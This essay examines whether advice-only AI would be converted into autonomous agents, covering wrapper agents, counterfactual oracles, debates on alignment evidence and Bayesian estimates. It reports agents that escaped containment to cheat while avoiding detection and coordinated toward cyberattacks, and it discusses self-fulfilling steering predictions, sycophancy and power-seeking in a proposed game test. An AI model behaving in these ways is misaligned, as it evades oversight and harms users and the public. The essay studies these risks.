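| A working agent usually brought small rewards | a superhuman agent might be worth enormously more | strengthens it for willingness |

Because the designs were public, the early cases mostly show that an assistant can pass on and recombine what programmers already knew. Models have since gone well beyond public knowledge in at least one field. *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Anthropic then used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

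This makes it more plausible that a superhuman adviser could invent a new kind of agent. But nobody has a program that can check in advance whether an agent will work in the real world, the way programs can check work in mathematics. The experiments in which models designed agents relied on running the drafts and scoring them.

How much an adviser loses without such tests depends on its accuracy. Errors add up across the parts of a program as they do across the steps of a task. If 100 parts must all work, an adviser that gets 95% of them right will almost never produce a program that works on the first run. An adviser that gets 99.9% right will do so 90% of the time. A sufficiently accurate adviser could therefore do without most of the corrections that Nakajima's generation of users had to request. It would still need to know the conditions the program would meet, which it may not be able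 to work out by intelligence alone. In Project Fetch, the trouble with a green ball on green artificial grass was easy to see on the spot but hard to foresee without being told the colours.

Guarding access to a superhuman system reduces the number of people who can try to build an agent with it. It also concentrates that opportunity with the operator, who could build an agent without getting past any guard. Since a superhuman agent could be worth far more than a shop's automated inbox, an operator might decide that it was giving up too much by keeping to the boundary it had set for others.

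Selective publicity makes readers overestimate sufficiency and underestimate willingness. It hides most abandoned attempts, which are evidence against sufficiency but also show that people were willing to try. Suppose 1,000 people try to build an agent and 5% succeed. If half of the 50 who succeed post about it, along with 2% of the 950 who fail, readers see 25 successes and 19 failures. The apparent success rate is 57%, more than eleven times the true rate, and readers see only 44 of the 1,000 people who tried.

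Together, the last three differences in the table could matter a great deal. An isolated superhuman adviser would probably exist alongside ordinary agents that can already finish many projects. Its users could have those agents implement and test its answers, so it would not have to explain everything a person would need to know to do the work by hand. It might need to supply only the part that the agents could not work out.

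### Would the adviser steer its users?

The cases since 2023 hardly test Armstrong's prediction that a tool's advice would lead its users to make it an agent, because the users in those cases already wanted an agent. The theoretical argument starts from the fact that answers affect what people do. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which sets out Bengio's Scientist AI plan, acknowledges that an oracle with its own goals could pursue them through its users. It adds that even a system that only tries to predict correctly can change the outcome by announcing its prediction.

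*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) gives the example of someone who asks a question-answering system for the price of a share in a week's time, intending to trade on the answer. If the system predicts a collapse and enough traders believe it, they sell and the price collapses. A system that learns to maximise its accuracy score may come to favour such self-fulfilling predictions. The paper concludes that the standard design has both the incentive and the ability to influence the world.

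Armstrong and O'Rourke's *counterfactual oracle* removes that incentive. On some occasions, chosen at random, a machine hides the answer from everyone and later compares it with the true outcome. The system earns a score only on those occasions, and whenever somebody reads the answer, the score is zero. If ε is the probability that the machine hides the answer, the expected score is

ε × (expected accuracy when nobody reads the answer).

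Readers cannot change this quantity, so the system gains nothing by influencing them. The design works best for questions that a machine can score without anyone seeing the answer, such as what a future price will be. It also doesn't change users' own motives, so a person who wants an agent can still ask for help building one, and an adviser with no incentive to influence anyone might provide it.

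Current models show a tendency that looks a little like steering. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that language models repeatedly rank AI first when people ask them to recommend options in several fields. Salomons's experience with Claude, which kept recommending a paid model for his running dashboard, fits the pattern. But a model may favour AI simply because its training text is full of enthusiasm for AI.

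Steering would also require people to follow the advice. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants decided on a donation after talking to an AI adviser, talking to another person, or receiving no advice. They found the AI advisers more trustworthy and convincing than the human ones, but also more sycophantic (readier to flatter or agree). Donations did not differ between the three groups. This is mildly reassuring about present chatbots, but a donation is a single decision that often depends on a person's values. Users who have asked for a program may accept technical suggestions much more readily, and a superhuman adviser could be far more persuasive.

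### Would the agent keep to its user's goals?

The agents of spring 2023 often strayed from their tasks, but mostly because they got confused. More recent agents have strayed in more serious ways. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026), Bengio describes agents that escaped containment to cheat on assigned tasks while trying to avoid detection, and others that coordinated towards goals nobody had specified, such as launching cyberattacks.

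None of these incidents involved someone converting an advice-only AI into an agent, but they make it harder to assume that an agent will do what its user wants just because the user set the goal. Someone who converted a superhuman adviser would face the same problem with a more capable system, and might get only one chance to solve it.

The adviser's good behaviour may not carry over to the agent. Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI risk on LessWrong, gives the example of language models that developers have trained never to talk about murder. An agent made from them would still have to reason about deaths it might cause, if only to avoid causing them. If it were generally intelligent, it would find another way to represent the forbidden idea. Ruthenis concludes that restrictions on the models may fail in the agent as a whole.

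A contributor to *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* argues that once people know how to give the right goals to an AGI (artificial general intelligence, an AI with the broad intellectual abilities of a human being), they could probably use the same methods to build agents with the wrong ones. On this view the danger exists with or without tool AIs, so it is not an objection to advice-only AI in particular. Even if someone succeeded in turning a tool into an agent, that would not show whether the agent obeyed its maker or whether its maker had good aims.

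### Would it give its holder decisive power?

An agent gives whoever controls it decisive power only if it can achieve far more than rival people and systems, and keeps that lead long enough that they cannot catch up. No agent in the record came close to this. HustleGPT's reported revenue was $130, and ChaosGPT had posted two tweets when Vice wrote about it. ChatGPT's wide release also meant that anyone who built a good agent had many competitors with the same model.

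Isolating an AI adviser would make it harder to convert into an autonomous agent, but if one person did convert it, nobody outside the group with access would have an equivalent system.

In 2023, Zvi Mowshowitz looked for signs that agents were becoming dangerous in this sense. He discussed a suggestion by the software entrepreneur Amjad Masad that the ultimate test of an agent is whether it can make money. Mowshowitz asked how far an agent that made a profit, without a severe limit on the amount, would be from reinvesting it and seeking other resources and power. The limit matters a great deal, because an agent that started with $1,000 and doubled its money every month would pass $1 billion in 20 months, while at 14% a year, a very good return for an investor, it would need more than a century.

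He also proposed an experiment in an online game with many human players. Researchers would give an agent a goal such as collecting as much gold as possible, without telling it to take over the game. They would make a takeover possible, for instance by letting the agent buy more accounts with gold it had earned. The test could show whether an agent would seek power as a means to an ordinary goal, and whether it would succeed. Success in a game would be weak evidence that an agent could overcome real governments and armies. Mowshowitz warned that the test could be dangerous with a sufficiently capable agent, because it could talk to the human players and act outside the game through them.

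### Do present AIs tell us anything about far more capable ones?

Researchers in *alignment*, the attempt to make AI systems do what people intend, have disagreed about a similar inference. Ruthenis (2023) argues in *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* that evidence from language models has almost no bearing on AGI.

People can plan in secret, deceive one another and fight over small differences in values. The fear about AGI is that a system with these abilities, but much more intelligent, would defeat its human opponents. Studies of language models had found no sign of such secret planning, and some researchers took this as reassurance about AGI. Ruthenis accepted the finding but concluded that language models lack an ability AGI would need, which makes them both safe and limited. He compared relying on them to learn about AGI to studying gorilla brains to win philosophical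 debates against humans.

The practical worry is that a developer correctly decides that today's models are harmless, then keeps assuming so after changing the design to remove some limitation. The change also removes whatever made the models harmless, but the developer still thinks of the system as a language model and doesn't check.

Ruthenis's core claim was that a future system may work differently inside, so people have little evidence that it will share the limitations of present models. Many readers thought "nearly no data" went too far. One replied that experiments designed for the purpose could yield significant data, even if ordinary chatbots' good behaviour could not. Ruthenis conceded that the title might not have been the most accurate but mostly stood by it.

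Another reader imagined people who fear an alien invasion and capture an animal from the aliens' planet that is as clever as a chimpanzee. The reader argued that it would surely be informative if the animal learned to follow instructions and summarise novels without showing hidden aims. Ruthenis answered with a tribe that adopts a puppy from a nearby civilisation and can learn little from its loyalty about whether the civilisation's rulers intend to take the tribe's land. The two analogies rest on different assumptions about how closely AGI will resemble language models, which is the point in dispute.

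A further objection was that very capable agents might be language models with scaffolds. If the models could do difficult planning only in writing, people could read the plans. The reader who raised this thought it about 15% likely that AI could automate research while still being unable to do complicated planning without writing it down. Another thought the chance was much higher. A third expected dangerous agency to come from scaffolds and similar structures, with systems remaining tools until somebody made them into agents. If so, today's wrapper agents are early examples of the systems that matter.

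Ruthenis was wrong about how far language models would go. The 2023 post predicted that they would produce no stellar scientific discoveries, but Claude helped prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. *A Bear Case*, from March 2025, predicted that no known kind of progress would be enough for AGI. In a September 2025 comment under Zvi Mowshowitz's *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI* (2025), Ruthenis was surer than ever that language models would not scale to AGI, but still gave about a 20% chance that they would lead to a transformative technology or a catastrophe.

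That error weakens the argument about inference less than it weakens the forecasts. Developers enlarged the models of 2023 and also trained them to reason and to act over many steps. The agents Bengio describes then did things that the chatbots of 2023 had given little reason to expect. This is roughly the pattern Ruthenis feared, although the incidents don't show that the new training caused the misbehaviour.

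The evidence about willingness and wrapper agents carries over fairly well to superhuman systems, because conversion depends less than alignment does on what happens inside the AI. Willingness depends on people, who will be much the same when superhuman advisers exist, and the scaffold's loop works with any system that returns usable answers. Ruthenis's objection is stronger against claims about what a new kind of adviser would choose to say, or whether an agent built from its answers would share its goals. It also applies to sufficiency in isolation, because nobody has seen what a superhuman adviser's answers would contain.

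### Were the early programs agents in the dangerous sense?

In spring 2023, Sarah Constantin raised a different doubt, about what people had built. She agreed that a sufficiently powerful AI pursuing its own goals was physically possible and would threaten humanity, but she did not think programs like Auto-GPT were early versions of one. Mowshowitz reports that she thought a dangerous agent would need two things that researchers were nowhere near creating.

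A dangerous agent would need a causal model, which represents what would happen if the agent acted differently. Without one, a program might associate umbrellas with rain but be unable to predict whether opening an umbrella would make it rain. The agent would also have to keep pursuing the same goal when its description of the world changed, even after discovering that its old concepts were wrong. Constantin's example of a program that falls short is a chess program that has learned from one notation for positions and generally cannot use its knowledge with another.

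Constantin also distinguished between people working on autopilot and people who stop to model a situation and look for new solutions. Mowshowitz took this to mean that a wrapper agent might handle autopilot work, which fills much of the working day, and be valuable without being dangerous. Constantin did not expect the dangerous kind of agent in the 2020s and thought it unlikely in the 2030s.

One reader replied to the chess example that a programmer can connect a chess program to a second program that recognises pictures of boards. Another objected that this makes two AIs and some connecting code, and that the chess program itself has learned nothing. Both descriptions are correct, but the first is more useful to someone who cares about what the combined system can do. A scaffold is this kind of connecting code.

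Mowshowitz made a similar reply about goals. He thought scaffolds could eventually keep an agent to its goal about as well as a person keeps to one. He expected this to take years of tinkering by people across the internet, whereas a novice might build a simple agent in a day. He also did not see how a model could represent the world well without representing causes, so he expected models to get better at representing causes as they improved overall.

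Agents have since improved much faster than Constantin's account suggested. By 2026, models could complete software tasks that would take a professional a full day, according to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*. For such a task, an agent must pursue a goal over many steps and work out why its code fails, which is hard without some grasp of causes. It doesn't have to keep the same goal while its concepts change deeply, so her stricter condition remains largely untested.

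Her objection still limits what BabyAGI and Auto-GPT can show. They are evidence that people could turn a chat model into a program that carries out tasks in a loop. If a dangerous agent needs something more, those programs show only that people got part of the way from a chat model to a dangerous agent.

### How far should the cases change anyone's mind?

Bayes' rule gives a way to calculate this. For any claim,

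odds after = odds before × P(cases | claim true) / P(cases | claim false).

The fraction, called the likelihood ratio, measures how much better the claim predicts the cases than its denial does. The probabilities below are illustrative because nobody has measured them.

If people with an adviser will try to turn it into an agent, something like BabyAGI, Auto-GPT and the trading bots was very likely to appear, say with probability 0.95. If that claim is false, such cases would be surprising, say with probability 0.05. The first probability is 19 times the second, so someone who thought the claim 50% likely should now think it 95% likely.

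The cases are weak evidence that an isolated superhuman adviser's answers are enough to produce a capable agent. Suppose the cases again have a probability of 0.95 if this claim is true, and 0.80 if it is false. The second figure is high because the agents' makers had an API, public designs and the chance to test their code. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.19, which raises a prior probability of 50% to only 54%.

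| Probability before | After, for willingness | After, for sufficiency in isolation |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 83% | 23% |
| 50% | 95% | 54% |
| 80% | 99% | 83% |

The public cases should bring people who disagree about willingness fairly close together, but should hardly change their disagreement about isolated advisers. The ratio of 19 is for people in general. For a small group of vetted operators, the public cases might have probability 0.60 even if nobody in the group would try. A reader who began with a 50% probability that someone in the group would try should then move only to 61%.

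Applying the sufficiency ratio again for each new agent would be a mistake, because the agents are not independent cases. Ten independent cases with a ratio of 1.19 would raise a 50% probability to about 85%, but thousands of wrapper agents that call the same few models share most of their advantages. Once we know that wrappers work, another one adds almost no evidence about an adviser that no program can call.

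The same reasoning applies to Ruthenis's debate. One commenter put the likelihood ratio for the alignment evidence from language models at between 1.5 and 2, which would raise a probability of 50% to between 60% and 67%. Another noted that the theories predicting catastrophe from far more capable AI also predict roughly the good behaviour seen in present systems. If they predict it as well as rival theories do, the ratio is 1, and the behaviour shouldn't change anyone's mind about them.

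A more informative test of sufficiency would copy the conditions of isolation. Researchers could give one team a fixed number of text answers from a present-day model, with reviewers reading each one, and give a comparison team the same amount of time but only published sources. Each team would have to produce an agent that runs without any language model. Suppose the team with the model had a 30% chance of a clear win if isolated superhuman advisers are sufficient, and a 5% chance if they are not. A clear win would raise a 50% estimate that they are sufficient to 86%. Any other result would lower it only to 42%, because a superhuman adviser might succeed where today's model had failed.
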